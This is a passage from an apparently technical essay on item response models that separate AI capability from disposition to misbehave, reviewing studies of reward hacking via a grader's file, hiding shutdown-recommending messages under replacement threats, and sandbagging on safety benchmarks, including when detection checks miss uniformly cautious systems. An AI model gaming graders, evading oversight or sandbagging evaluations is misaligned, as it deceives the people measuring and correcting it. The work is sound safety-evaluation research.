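For misbehavior, a tester could rate how much searching and reasoning it takes to find and use the grader's file, then measure the system's ability on harmless items with the same demands. If its ability exceeds the demand by one unit on a logistic scale, c is about 0.73. Systems have little reason to refuse or underperform on harmless items, unless they are trying to look weak in general. But this method assumes that noticing a shortcut takes the same abilities as the harmless items. Recognition questions on a few scenarios would be a good check on that assumption.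 The paper suggests extending its scales to propensities. A rubric for temptation could supply t in the same way, but none of the 18 rubrics measures temptation.

The ratings also have to vary in the right way. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) rated 19,535 benchmark items for eight capabilities. They simulated 20 AI systems with known capabilities and tried to recover those capabilities from the systems' successes and failures. Their formula has a setting that ranges from averaging the margins, as in a compensatory model, to making the result depend only on the weakest capability.

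With averaging, estimates were least accurate for the three capabilities that nearly every item required, with correlations of 0.61, 0.67 and 0.73 between true and estimated values. These rose to 0.83, 0.90 and 0.92 at the setting Prunty and colleagues chose, which gives more weight to the weakest capability. This is probably because, when one capability limits performance on an item, the result mainly reflects that capability. The simulation used the same rule to generate and analyze the data, so it can't show that real AI systems follow that rule.

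In the product model, either low capability (θ) or low disposition (δ) can prevent misbehavior, so testers need some scenarios that are very tempting but hard to exploit and others that are easy to exploit but barely tempting. If difficulty and temptation always rise together, the results will do little to separate θ from δ.

Prunty and colleagues also found that the estimates need a fixed reference point. When they gave each system its own baseline in addition to its capabilities, they could still recover its relative strengths and weaknesses, but the correlation for its overall level fell to 0.12, from 0.98 with one baseline for all systems. Raising all of a system's capabilities and lowering its baseline by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged, so no data from that system can separate the two. The same problem would affect δ if an analyst gave each system its own baseline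 level of temptation.

### How many items are enough?

Wu, Martinková and Erosheva (2026), in *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models*, prove a result about how many single-trait items a test needs. Their models relax the all-or-nothing skills of DINA. Each test-taker has a mastery score between 0 and 1 for each skill, which is the probability that the skill is available on any given item. For an item that requires two skills, the DINA version becomes

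P = g + (1 − s − g) × m1 × m2,

where m1 and m2 are the mastery scores and g and s are the guess and slip parameters. If m1 is c and m2 is d, this is the product model with a floor and a ceiling, except that c and d stay the same from item to item.

A pure item requires only one skill. Wu and colleagues show that two pure items for each skill, plus a third for one of them, are enough to separate the skills, so two skills need five pure items. The core of the proof is a calculation with exactly five pure items. These items have 32 possible patterns of passes and failures, whose probabilities add up to 1, so the data supply 31 independent quantities. The model has 21 unknowns at this stage, and the calculation shows that, in general, any small change in them alters at least one of the 31 quantities.

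This rules out a continuous range of equally good solutions, such as the endless pairs of c and d with the same product, but there could still be a finite number of separate solutions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a test that fails it may still work. Wu and colleagues checked two real exams. A fraction subtraction exam with 20 items and eight skills has only three pure items, so the theorem doesn't cover it. An English grammar exam with 28 items and three skills has at least three pure items for each skill, so it easily meets the condition.

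A test of misbehavior could meet the condition with three capability-only items and two disposition-only items. Recognition questions can serve as the capability-only items. The disposition-only items would need to involve misbehavior that every system can carry out, such as choosing a supplied harmful tool. The worked example above had no such items and still produced an estimate, but it assumed no accidents or slips and measured each system's rates directly through repeated runs.

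The theorem concerns what could be learned about the items and the distribution of traits from an unlimited number of test-takers. It doesn't guarantee a precise estimate for any one system. It also assumes that a pure item measures the same trait as the mixed items do, which is the most doubtful assumption when the trait is a disposition.

### Fitting the model to few AI systems

Even with enough data to identify a product model, fitting it is difficult. Tamano and Mochihashi (2023), in *Dynamical Non-Compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation*, cite a 2003 study by Bolt and Lall, which found that such models need large samples and still give less precise estimates than compensatory ones. Part of the difficulty is that multiplying a bell-curve prior by a product of logistic curves gives a posterior with no simple formula. Markov chain Monte Carlo approximates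 the posterior by drawing many random samples from it, which can be slow.

Tamano and Mochihashi instead use variational approximation, which finds the bell curve closest to the true posterior. They apply it to students whose skills change as they practice. Fixing every discrimination at 1, as in Whitely's model, leaves fewer parameters to estimate, and in most of their simulations they could still infer the skills well enough.

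With some changes, the method might be able to track capability and disposition across successive versions of an AI system. In the students' model, a skill changes only around questions that use it, whereas a new version of an AI system can change in every respect at once. A bell curve may also approximate the posterior poorly when a capable system has a clean record. The record rules out high values of δ but hardly distinguishes between low ones, so the posterior is lopsided.

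The small number of AI systems is a more basic limit. An exam may have thousands of test-takers, while Ruan and colleagues tested five systems and Thaman tested 13. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of fitting three common item response models, using 18,000 simulated conditions based on six AI benchmarks. Such benchmarks have fewer test-takers and far more items than exams, and the systems' capabilities often form clusters instead of a bell curve. Traditional methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle the size but gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few systems or their capabilities did not follow a bell curve.

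Jiang and colleagues studied only capability. Separating capability from disposition is probably harder, because there is more to estimate and misbehavior is often rare. Several versions of a system from one developer may also share both their abilities and their safety training, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated systems.

Larger datasets exist for question-answering tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyzes the answers of 192 AI systems to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Tests of agents on long tasks cost much more per run, so their datasets are unlikely to get this large soon. For these tests, it seems better to fix item difficulties in advance with rubrics and estimate each system's traits separately than to estimate everything from a small dataset.

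Repeated runs can make up for some of the shortage. A tester can give an AI system the same question 50 times and get independent answers by starting a new session each time, which wouldn't work with a person. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that combines repeated yes-or-no results with the probabilities that systems assign to their answers. Its simulations use five repeats of each kind per item. Probabilities could make recognition questions more efficient, since one response would show how confident the system is that the file is a shortcut. They are less useful for free-choice runs, where misbehavior may take dozens of steps and no single probability describes it. Testers also need a variety of scenarios, because a thousand runs of one task would establish how often a system uses the grader's file but reveal little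 about what it does when the shortcut is a different one.

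## How does a compensatory model mislead?

A product model is hard to fit, while any statistics package can run a logistic regression, which adds its terms together. A researcher can therefore easily end up with a compensatory model of AI misbehavior without deciding that capability and disposition can make up for each other. If they can't, the model goes wrong in predictable ways.

### Inability that looks like restraint

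A system with θ = −4.6 has c = 0.01 in a scenario where b and t are both zero. A clean record over 100 runs puts P below about 0.03, or −3.5 on the logit scale. In the compensatory model, P = σ(θ + δ), so θ + δ must be below −3.5 and δ must be below about 1.1. In the product model, P cannot exceed c, so the same record is compatible with any δ.

The compensatory limit rests on the assumption that a strong disposition would have made up for the missing capability. Under that assumption, a system with δ = 3 would misbehave in 17% of runs and have about a one in 100 million chance of a clean record. Under the product model, it would misbehave in less than 1% of runs and have a 39% chance of a clean record.

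Longer clean records give these upper limits on δ:

| Clean runs | Compensatory | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | none |
| 300 | 0.0 | none |
| 1,000 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| 3,000 | −2.3 | −2.2 |

After 300 clean runs, an analyst using the compensatory model would conclude, without support from the record, that the system would misbehave less than half the time if it were able to. By 3,000 runs, the two limits almost coincide, because the models give nearly the same probabilities when both traits are low. A long enough test would therefore correct the mistake, provided the analyst knew θ, b and t exactly.

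A prior on δ doesn't prevent the mistake. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then 100 clean runs lower the mean to −0.2 under the product model and to −0.7 under the compensatory model.

### Test-takers with one strong trait and one weak one

In practice, analysts must estimate the traits and the item parameters from the same data. In *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025) worked out what happens to the trait estimates when an analyst fits a compensatory model to data from a product model.

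They start from a learner's true skills and ask which way the fitted model will push the estimates. On each item, they compare the true probability of success with the probability that the fitted model gives for the same skills. If the true probability is 0.2 and the fitted one is 0.6, the learner will fail more often than the model predicts, so the item pulls the estimates down. If the true probability is the higher one, the item pulls them up. The pull on each skill is proportional to the discrimination that the fitted model gives that skill on that item. The sum of the pulls over all items, plus the pull of the prior toward the average, gives the approximate direction of the error. (In mathematical terms, it is the gradient of the fitted model's objective at the true skills.)

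The contour lines from section 2 help explain the result. On a typical item, the true 50% line is L-shaped and the fitted one is straight, so they cross twice. Learners beyond the crossings have one high skill and one low skill. The fitted model predicts that they will usually succeed, but they usually fail. In the small region between the crossings, learners have balanced skills and do better than the model predicts.

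When an item is harder on one trait than on the other, that difference determines which trait a compensatory model underestimates. Suppose that nearly every AI system can carry out a certain exploit, but few are inclined to. Results on this scenario will mostly follow disposition, so the fitted model gives disposition a large weight and capability a small one. A system that is strongly inclined to use the exploit but can't carry it out will never misbehave. Because capability has so little weight, this clean record mostly lowers the estimate of the system's disposition.

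Tamano and colleagues checked the argument with a simulated test of 120 items. Ten needed only the first skill, ten needed only the second, and 100 needed both. They drew two uncorrelated skills for each of 1,000,000 learners, generated answers from the product model and fitted the compensatory model to those answers. The predicted direction of the errors correlated at about 0.9 with the actual errors.

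They then sorted the learners into 16 groups by their level on each skill. For learners in the top quarter on one skill and the bottom quarter on the other, the fitted model underestimated the high skill by 0.39 standard deviations if it was the first skill and by 0.44 if it was the second. Its estimates of the low skill were within 0.02 of the truth. For learners in the bottom quarter on both, it overestimated the first skill by 0.17 and the second by 0.16. For learners in the top quarter on both, it underestimated the skills by only about 0.05 and 0.06.

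These were simulated learners, so applying the result to AI misbehavior is an inference. If the result carries over, a compensatory model will underestimate the disposition of systems that are inclined to misbehave but unable to, and slightly overestimate the disposition of systems that are neither inclined nor able. If one group of incapable systems came from the top quarter on disposition and another from the bottom quarter, the true difference in disposition between them would be about 2.5 standard deviations, and the estimated difference about 1.9. For a capable system with a weak disposition, the disposition estimate would be about right and the capability estimate too low.

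Both the wrong formula and the prior contribute to these errors. As section 4 explained, a prior pulls an estimate toward the average when the data carry little information, even in a product model. When Tamano and colleagues calculated the direction of the errors without the prior, the high skill was still underestimated, but the overestimation moved from learners low on both skills to learners near the average. The prior therefore probably accounts for much of the 0.16 and 0.17, and for some unknown part of the 0.39 and 0.44.

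A typical test of AI misbehavior could produce larger errors than this simulation did. The simulation's 20 single-skill items gave the fitted model some direct evidence about each skill, but few tests of AI systems include items that depend on disposition alone.

### Small average errors

Earlier research was much more reassuring. Spray and colleagues matched the compensatory and noncompensatory models on a 20-item test and found that the two produced almost the same distribution of total scores. The share of test-takers with any given score differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. To tell the models apart reliably from total scores, an analyst would need at least 1,678 scores from each if the two skills were uncorrelated, and 15,311 if the correlation was 0.75. Even an ideal observer who knew everything about both models could correctly identify which one had produced a response to a single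 item at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

DeMars simulated data from two kinds of noncompensatory model and found that the compensatory model recovered people's traits about as well as the correct model did, but the correct model predicted their response probabilities better.

Buchholz and Hartig (2018), in *The impact of ignoring the partially compensatory relation between ability dimensions*, found that the error from wrongly fitting a compensatory model depends on how abilities are distributed. When they drew abilities from a bell-shaped distribution, using the wrong model made a negligible difference to test scores. When they drew them from a uniform distribution, which has more people at the extremes, the compensatory model greatly underestimated high abilities in people whose other ability was low. This error is hard to see in an average over everyone if few people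 have such uneven abilities.

The share of uneven test-takers depends strongly on the correlation between the traits. If two traits follow a bell curve and are uncorrelated, about 5% of test-takers are more than one standard deviation above average on one trait and more than one below average on the other. That share falls to about 0.04% with a correlation of 0.75 and rises to about 18% with a correlation of −0.75.

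Spray and colleagues noted that the differences between the compensatory and noncompensatory models might become significant if abilities were negatively correlated, but they considered this unlikely for the tests they had in mind. School skills are usually positively correlated, so psychometricians have had good reason not to worry about these differences. For AI systems, a negative correlation between capability and disposition is quite possible, as section 3 explained.

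The average error also matters less when the decision concerns a single system. Tamano and colleagues point out that even when the skills tested by an entrance exam are highly correlated, a student with uneven skills will still get too low a score on the better one, which can have serious consequences for that student. A developer who wants to know whether it is safe to make a weak system more capable is in a similar position.

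The developer would not be able to tell from the software's output that the model is wrong. Tamano and colleagues compared the usual standard errors of the item parameters with ones that allow for the model being wrong, and the underlying variances differed by less than 1.5% on average. The usual standard errors therefore describe random error well but leave out the error from using the wrong formula.

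A good ranking of test-takers isn't a sufficient check either. In simulations of students whose skills change with practice, Tamano and Mochihashi found that the compensatory model's estimates correlated highly with the true skills when there were only two skills. But its average error was the largest of the models they tried, because its estimates were too low overall. If the same happened with AI systems, a compensatory model could rank their dispositions fairly well and still make all of them look safer than they are.

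Fewer studies have examined the reverse mistake of fitting a product model to compensatory data. Tamano and colleagues expect the errors to change sign, so that the model would overestimate the lower of two uneven skills, but they have not confirmed this. If they are right, a capable system with little inclination to misbehave would look more inclined than it is.

### Incentives that seem to work better on capable systems

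Compensatory models also mislead researchers who don't estimate any traits and only want to know how much an incentive affects behavior. A logistic regression expresses that effect as an odds ratio, which is the odds of misbehavior with the incentive divided by the odds without it. The odds are P/(1 − P), where P is the probability of misbehavior. If capability and the incentive add on the logit scale, the odds ratio is the same for a weak system as for a strong one.

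In the product model it isn't. Suppose that an incentive raises d from d1 to d2 and doesn't affect c. The misbehavior rate goes from c·d1 to c·d2, and the odds ratio is

(d2/d1) × (1 − c·d1)/(1 − c·d2).

Here are the odds ratios for two incentives, one that raises a moderate disposition and one that raises a very low one:

| c | d from 0.5 to 0.9 | d from 0.01 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
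| 0.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

For the moderate disposition, the same change in d gives an odds ratio of 9 in a fully capable system and 1.8 in one that is rarely able to misbehave. A researcher who saw only the odds ratios might conclude that AI systems become more sensitive to incentives as they improve. Much of the drop in the odds ratio occurs between c = 1 and c = 0.9. When the disposition is weak, capability hardly affects the odds ratio, because the rate of misbehavior stays far below its ceiling, c.

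Accidents and false alarms remove this protection. If they put a floor of 0.02 under the recorded rate of misbehavior, the incentive that raises d from 0.01 to 0.05 has an odds ratio of 2.4 at c = 1 but only 1.1 at c = 0.05. The weak system deliberately misbehaves so rarely that accidents and false alarms hide most of the change.

Capability can also affect whether the incentive works. If a system doesn't notice a threat in its emails, the threat can't influence it. Suppose a system notices the incentive in only 5% of runs but is always able to misbehave. If noticing the incentive raises d from 0.5 to 0.9, the overall rate goes from 50% to 52%, an odds ratio of 1.08. In this case the odds ratio for rare misbehavior shrinks too, from 5.2 to 1.2.

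Researchers can check for a ceiling by comparing the misbehavior rates with and without the incentive. When there are no accidents and the incentive doesn't affect c, the rate with the incentive divided by the rate without it is d2/d1, whatever c is. In the first column of the table, this ratio is 1.8 in every row. If the ratio of rates is constant across systems while the odds ratio rises with capability, a ceiling is a plausible explanation. If both rise, something other than a ceiling is affecting the rates.

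### The UK AI Security Institute's propensity study

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to which this applies. The researchers tested 23 AI systems in 11 simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 runs. Each workplace offers a chance for what they call unsanctioned behavior, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the AI system down. They independently varied 12 features of the workplaces, including whether the system had an explicit goal, whether its goals conflicted with those of the people around it, and whether it was threatened with replacement.

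The researchers use an additive logistic regression in which every combination of system and workplace has its own baseline and each feature adds a fixed amount to the logit. When they fit it to several systems at once, they assume that a feature has the same effect on all of them. They prefer odds ratios to differences in rates because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change than a rise from 50% to 54%.

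That is a good reason, but it is weaker if the misbehavior rate has a ceiling. On the logit scale, a rise from 33% to 50% is an odds ratio of about 2. If the system can misbehave in only 60% of runs, the same rise means d went from 0.55 to 0.83, which is an odds ratio of about 4.

Järviniemi and colleagues divided the systems into four groups by capability and fitted the model to each group. Their most consistent finding was that goal conflict had more effect on the more capable groups, although individual systems varied a lot.

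The details of the study make it unlikely that a ceiling on the weaker systems' behavior is the main explanation for this trend. Such a ceiling could in principle have produced it, since the weaker systems might have overlooked the opportunity to misbehave or failed to understand that there was a conflict.

The trend comes largely from one workplace, GPU Procurement, and from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 systems. In this workplace, an employee asks the system to send an email opposing a large purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counts as misbehavior. Without a goal conflict, the Claude 4.5 systems practically never failed to send it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send it in 53% of all runs. About three quarters of the runs included a conflict, so its rate in those must have been roughly 70%.

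An effect this large would still be visible below a low ceiling. If a conflict raises d from 0.01 to 0.7, the odds ratio is 231 at c = 1 and still 72 at c = 0.05. Yet GPT-4o, in the least capable group, never misbehaved in 904 runs of the same workplace. If it had the same disposition as Sonnet 4.5, its c would have to be below about 0.01 to produce that record. Leaving an email unsent takes no skill, so a c that low would mean GPT-4o almost always overlooked the conflict, which the messages generally discussed over several paragraphs. The two systems more likely react differently to such conflicts.

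The clean records, where a system never misbehaved in a workplace, support the same conclusion. The researchers found them in 35 of the 66 combinations of system and workplace in the most capable group, but in only 13 of 55 in the least capable group. If inability were the main reason for clean records, they should have been more common among the weaker systems. When a system never misbehaves in a workplace, a very low baseline fits the data whatever effects the features have, so those runs provide almost no information about the effect of a goal conflict. The results for the most capable group therefore depend on fewer cases than the number of runs suggests.

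Järviniemi and colleagues don't regard their findings on trends as conclusive. In GPU Procurement, the Claude systems often asked the employee to clarify the request before sending anything, which may be sensible when a purchase is controversial. When the researchers excluded this workplace and three other ambiguous ones, the effect of goal conflict became much smaller in the two more capable groups. They also warn that the Claude 4.5 systems often suspected they were being tested, and that differences in capability and training make the propensities of different systems particularly difficult to compare.

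Another of the ambiguous workplaces shows how incompetence can distort an odds ratio. The system reviews records of tests on copies of itself and recommends whether to continue or halt deployment. Recommending continuation when the records contain cheating counts as misbehavior. Many systems didn't read all the records. Four of the five least capable systems misbehaved by this definition in 87% to 100% of runs, while five of the six most capable did so in at most 5%.

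Suppose a weak system recommends continuing by accident in 99% of runs, and a threat raises its deliberate misbehavior from 10% to 50% of the remaining runs. The overall rate rises only from 99.1% to 99.5%, which gives an odds ratio of 1.8 instead of the 9 found in the remaining runs alone. The weak system would seem insensitive to threats because it hadn't read the files. The researchers varied threats in this workplace but not goal conflict, so goal conflict can't explain the trend.

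The study also found that it made little difference whether the misbehavior would achieve anything. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the systems don't act mainly for the sake of consequences. They add that the cues about consequences were subtler than the others, and that they don't know whether the systems understood them. A system that missed these cues would show no effect even if it did act mainly for the sake of consequences.

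### Subtracting capability with a straight line

Some researchers try to remove the influence of capability from safety scores after scoring. They usually estimate how the scores change with general capability, subtract that trend, and treat what remains as the part that reflects safety.

The motive for controlling for capability is reasonable. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so developers could present capability gains as progress on safety. It discusses two remedies: comparing safety methods on the same AI system and using metrics that control for capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) controls for capability in safety benchmarks for AI agents. It measures capability with a composite of two tests of academic knowledge and removes the influence of capability from rank correlations, which use only the order of the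 systems.

Among 20 systems, the more capable ones tended to behave less safely in a separate test of agentic misalignment (a correlation of −0.44). After the correction, scores on three safety benchmarks correlated with safe behavior in that test at 0.37, 0.28 and 0.13. With so few systems, even the correlation of 0.37 could be due to chance.

In the product model, the influence of capability isn't a straight line. It is strong while c is rising and disappears once c is close to 1. A linear correction keeps subtracting after there is nothing left to correct. Here are five imaginary systems with the same disposition, d = 0.3, in a scenario with b = 0, together with the straight line that best fits their misbehavior rates:

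| θ | c | Misbehavior rate | Rate on the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 3.6% | 7.4% | −3.9 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0% | 14.2% | +0.8 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 26.4% | 20.9% | +5.5 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 29.5% | 27.6% | +1.9 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 29.9% | 34.3% | −4.4 |

After the correction, the most capable system looks the best behaved, and the one with intermediate capability looks the worst. A new system with θ = 8 and the same disposition would be 11 points below the line. Developers of the most capable systems would get credit for restraint that their systems don't have.

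An additive logistic model can make the error much larger. If an analyst fits such a model to the system with θ = 2 and assumes that each unit of θ adds 1 to the logit, which is about right for weak systems, the model predicts that the system with θ = 6 will misbehave in 95% of runs. The real rate is 30%, so the analyst would conclude that the second system's disposition was 3.8 logits weaker than the first's.

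Using ranks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a linear adjustment of the ranks makes the same allowance for capability among weak systems as among very capable ones. The order of the misbehavior rates depends a lot on capability among weak systems, but almost entirely on disposition among very capable ones.

The correction also has to use a measure of the capability that the misbehavior requires. Academic knowledge is at best a rough guide to whether a system can find a grader's file or hide a message. And if more capable systems do have better dispositions, subtracting the capability trend removes part of the difference the researcher wanted to measure.

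If a tester has a good estimate of c for each system, dividing the misbehavior rate by c is better than subtracting a straight-line trend. In the example above, division gives 0.3 for all five systems. Unlike subtracting the trend, it barely changes the rate when c is near 1.

*Safetywashing* argues that norms about how to adjust or report a score are likely to break down under pressure to improve it, and prefers benchmarks whose design already controls for capability. For misbehavior, such a benchmark would use scenarios that every system being compared can exploit. Comparing one system before and after safety training can also control for capability. If the training doesn't affect c, the ratio of the two misbehavior rates equals the ratio of the two values of d, even if c is unknown.

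## Has a product model been fitted to AI systems, and could data show that it is right?

A targeted search in early December 2026 found no study that had fitted a product model of capability and disposition to AI misbehavior. Researchers have fitted a product model to AI systems' answers to planning puzzles, where both traits are abilities, and have fitted other item response models to safety benchmarks. These studies don't show whether capability and disposition multiply, though an experiment could.

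### Two abilities in planning puzzles

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems from three families, Qwen, Gemma and Granite, on 1,040 planning items. Each item describes a small world with fixed rules, such as one where planes carry packages between airports. Some items are about which actions are possible now, or what an action would change. Others are about whether a fact could ever become true, or what has to be true at some point in every successful plan.

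The systems worked under three conditions: answering directly, reasoning step by step first, and keeping notes in files during the search. Nine systems under three conditions made 27 respondents for the model comparison. The two-trait product model was the one from section 2, with an ability in place of disposition. Lower numbers are better in every column:

| Model | Held-out loss | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
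| One trait | 0.357 | 21,245 | 21,460 |
| Two traits, compensatory | 0.353 | 23,033 | 23,462 |
| Two traits, product | 0.325 | 20,978 | 21,408 |

The held-out loss measures how well a model predicts answers it was not fitted to. A loss of 0.325 means the product model gave the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of about 0.72, compared with 0.70 for the other two models. AIC and BIC measure the fit to all the answers, with a penalty for each parameter. BIC's penalty also grows with the sample size.

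The product model has only a slightly lower BIC than the one-trait model, and this advantage depends on the sample size used to compute BIC. The gap between the AIC and BIC columns implies a sample size of nine, presumably the nine systems. If each of the 27 respondents counted separately, BIC would be about 22,656 for the one-trait model and 23,801 for the product model, clearly favoring the one-trait model. Using nine is defensible because three sets of answers from the same system are not independent. The held-out loss does not depend on this choice, so it is better evidence for the product model.

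The large win over the compensatory model is weaker evidence for the product model than it seems. The compensatory formula was P = σ(θ1 + θ2 − b), which gives both abilities the same weight on every item. Only their sum matters, so this is a one-trait model with twice as many parameters. Its poor AIC and BIC mostly reflect the penalty for parameters that can hardly improve the fit. The formula would have had only a small advantage over the one-trait model whatever the abilities were like, so that result doesn't support Huang and colleagues' inference that the two abilities can't replace each other.

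A stronger rival model would let the weights vary by item, so that some items depend mainly on one ability and some mainly on the other. The product model can already represent this, because each item has two difficulties. So its success may show only that planning takes two abilities, not that they multiply.

The two abilities seem to be different. Huang and colleagues distinguish operational reasoning, which is about single actions and their effects, from structural enumeration, which is about what is reachable at all. Larger systems were much better at operational reasoning but hardly better at structural enumeration.

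The researchers also tried to change one ability without the other. They gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the facts reachable in each puzzle, so it did not have to search for them. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 70% on items that asked whether some fact could become true. When they added these results to the fitted model, the estimate for structural enumeration rose (95% interval for the increase, 0.22 to 0.80), while the estimate for operational reasoning did not clearly change. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and a subtly wrong list lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points.

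This experiment is a good template for testing a product model of misbehavior. If a tester points out the grader's file to the AI system, its estimated capability should rise and its estimated disposition should stay the same. If the estimated disposition also changes, either the product model is wrong or the hint changed how tempting it was to misbehave.

### What safety studies have fitted

The largest item response analysis of safety benchmarks, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimates one trait per AI system on each of eight benchmarks, then looks for common factors behind the eight traits. Among the 134 systems with complete scores, three factors explained 77% of the variation, compared with 47% for a single factor. The researchers named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

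Refusal strictness looks like a disposition, because refusing takes little skill and systems that refused more of the harmful requests also refused more of the harmless requests that only sounded harmful. Truthfulness is more of a mixture of disposition and capability, since a system can give a false answer out of ignorance. The study has no items that measure only capability, which could separate the two explanations. As a check, the researchers fitted several traits to the individual items, but they used a model that adds the traits, so they did not test a product model either.

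Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted a single "safety ability" to each of six benchmarks. They mainly wanted to make testing more efficient and did not try to separate capability from disposition, so safety ability can reflect either. One of the benchmarks, WMDP, asks multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a bioweapon, and counts correct answers as unsafe. A system can therefore get a high safety ability on WMDP by knowing no biology, while on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, it can get one by refusing.

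The two kinds of item could be useful together, with WMDP's questions as capability-only items and requests for dangerous biological instructions as items that need both traits. But judges would have to score whether the instructions would work. If any attempt to comply counts as misbehavior, a system that knows no biology can still misbehave, so c is close to 1 for every system and the product depends almost entirely on disposition.

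In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (October 2026), Stewart, Botter and colleagues audited HarmBench to find out whether a single tendency to refuse could explain the scores of 81 AI systems on 398 items. A model with separate traits for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text had a held-out loss of 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best single-trait model. The traits for direct requests and longer scenarios were closely correlated (0.79), but the copyright trait was less closely related to them (0.45 and 0.60).

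Stewart and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that whether a system reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorized the text in training, while the other items depend on whether it refuses. This makes the copyright items good candidates for a product model, because a system reproduces a text only if it has memorized it and is willing to recite it. The audit identifies the problem but does not fit a product model. It gives every copyright item a single trait, which blends memorization with refusal, so it does not separate capability from disposition.

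Testers could probably do this with existing AI systems. If they can see the probabilities a system assigns to each next word, they can give it the opening of a text and check how much probability it assigns to the real continuation. That would measure memorization without asking the system to break a rule. They would then need to score the copyright items by whether the system reproduced the text.

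The audit also shows how a blended score can distort comparisons between developers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems differed on 13 items even among systems with similar overall refusal scores. When Stewart and colleagues scored the three types of request separately, the developers' systems differed on only one item. The researchers caution that this method may have hidden some real differences between the developers, because they estimated the separate scores from the same items they were checking.

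### A product of two curves for one propensity

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues come closest to keeping capability and disposition apart. Their hill-shaped curve is even a product of two logistic functions:

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is a propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. One of the paper's examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value. An overly cautious system will take the $10 and a reckless one will choose the 1% chance of $500, so P is low at both extremes of θ.

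Both factors depend on the same propensity, so the formula is not a model of capability times disposition. It does not include capability, which is why the researchers used easy items to estimate the propensities.

In a separate analysis, they did use both kinds of trait. They rated items from six ordinary benchmarks for 18 capability demands and three propensity demands. Then they trained a program to predict from the ratings whether an AI system would succeed on an item. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. On benchmarks that the program had not seen, adding the propensity ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 on average, and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 systems. On new items from familiar benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance.

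This is modest evidence that propensities matter for success at ordinary tasks, but we can learn little from it about how they combine with capability. The program was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It can approximate a sum, a product or something more complicated, so a better prediction does not favor any of them. Also, the outcome it predicted was success at a task, and a propensity can matter for misbehavior without affecting how many exam questions a system gets right.

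### Systems that hide how they behave

All of these fits assume that the AI systems behaved as they normally would. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested whether an item response model could reveal a system that was behaving abnormally. Systems were told that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then given harmful requests from HarmBench. The paper calls this sandbagging, but the systems hid their willingness to comply rather than an ability, so the deliberate underperformance was in d, not c.

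The main check flags systems that comply with requests nearly all others refuse but refuse requests most others accept, a pattern that a single level of refusal strictness can't explain. The researchers set the cutoff so that the check would wrongly flag 10% of normal systems. At that cutoff, the check caught 90% of runs in which a system was extra cautious only about the kind of harm it usually handled worst, and 97% of runs in which a certain phrase triggered the caution.

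When a system was extra cautious about everything, the check caught only 35% of runs. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains that such a system looks like a normal one with a different trait. Comparing its trait with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these runs. The two checks together caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind.

The comparison needs an earlier estimate made when the system was not hiding anything, and no such estimate exists for a system that has been cautious in every test. A product model would have the same weakness, since it would assign such a system a low δ and fit the data well. The experiments also used prompts, and the researchers expect that a system trained to evade the checks would be harder to catch.

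The check for strange patterns might also help us choose between the compensatory and product models. As section 6 explained, a compensatory model fitted to data from a product model overpredicts misbehavior by systems with one strong trait and one weak one. If the test also has items that need only one trait, the check could flag these systems as strange even though they are hiding nothing. A cluster of flags among them would be a reason to doubt the compensatory model.

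### A test with four kinds of system

A better overall fit would be fairly weak evidence for a product model of misbehavior, since the two kinds of model often differ little on average. A sharper test compares four kinds of AI system, with c and d each either 0.05 or 0.95. The product model gives these misbehavior rates:

| | Weak disposition (d = 0.05) | Strong disposition (d = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
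| Low capability (c = 0.05) | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| High capability (c = 0.95) | 0.0475 | 0.90 |

Suppose a tester knows every rate except the one for capable systems with a strong disposition. In a compensatory model, raising a trait multiplies the odds of misbehavior by a fixed amount. Raising one trait takes the rate from 0.0025 to 0.0475, which multiplies the odds by about 20. Raising both multiplies the odds by about 400, to roughly 1, so the predicted rate is 0.50. In the product model, raising each trait multiplies the probability by 19, so the predicted rate is 0.0025 × 19 × 19 ≈ 0.90. The two predictions for the missing rate therefore differ by about 40 percentage points.

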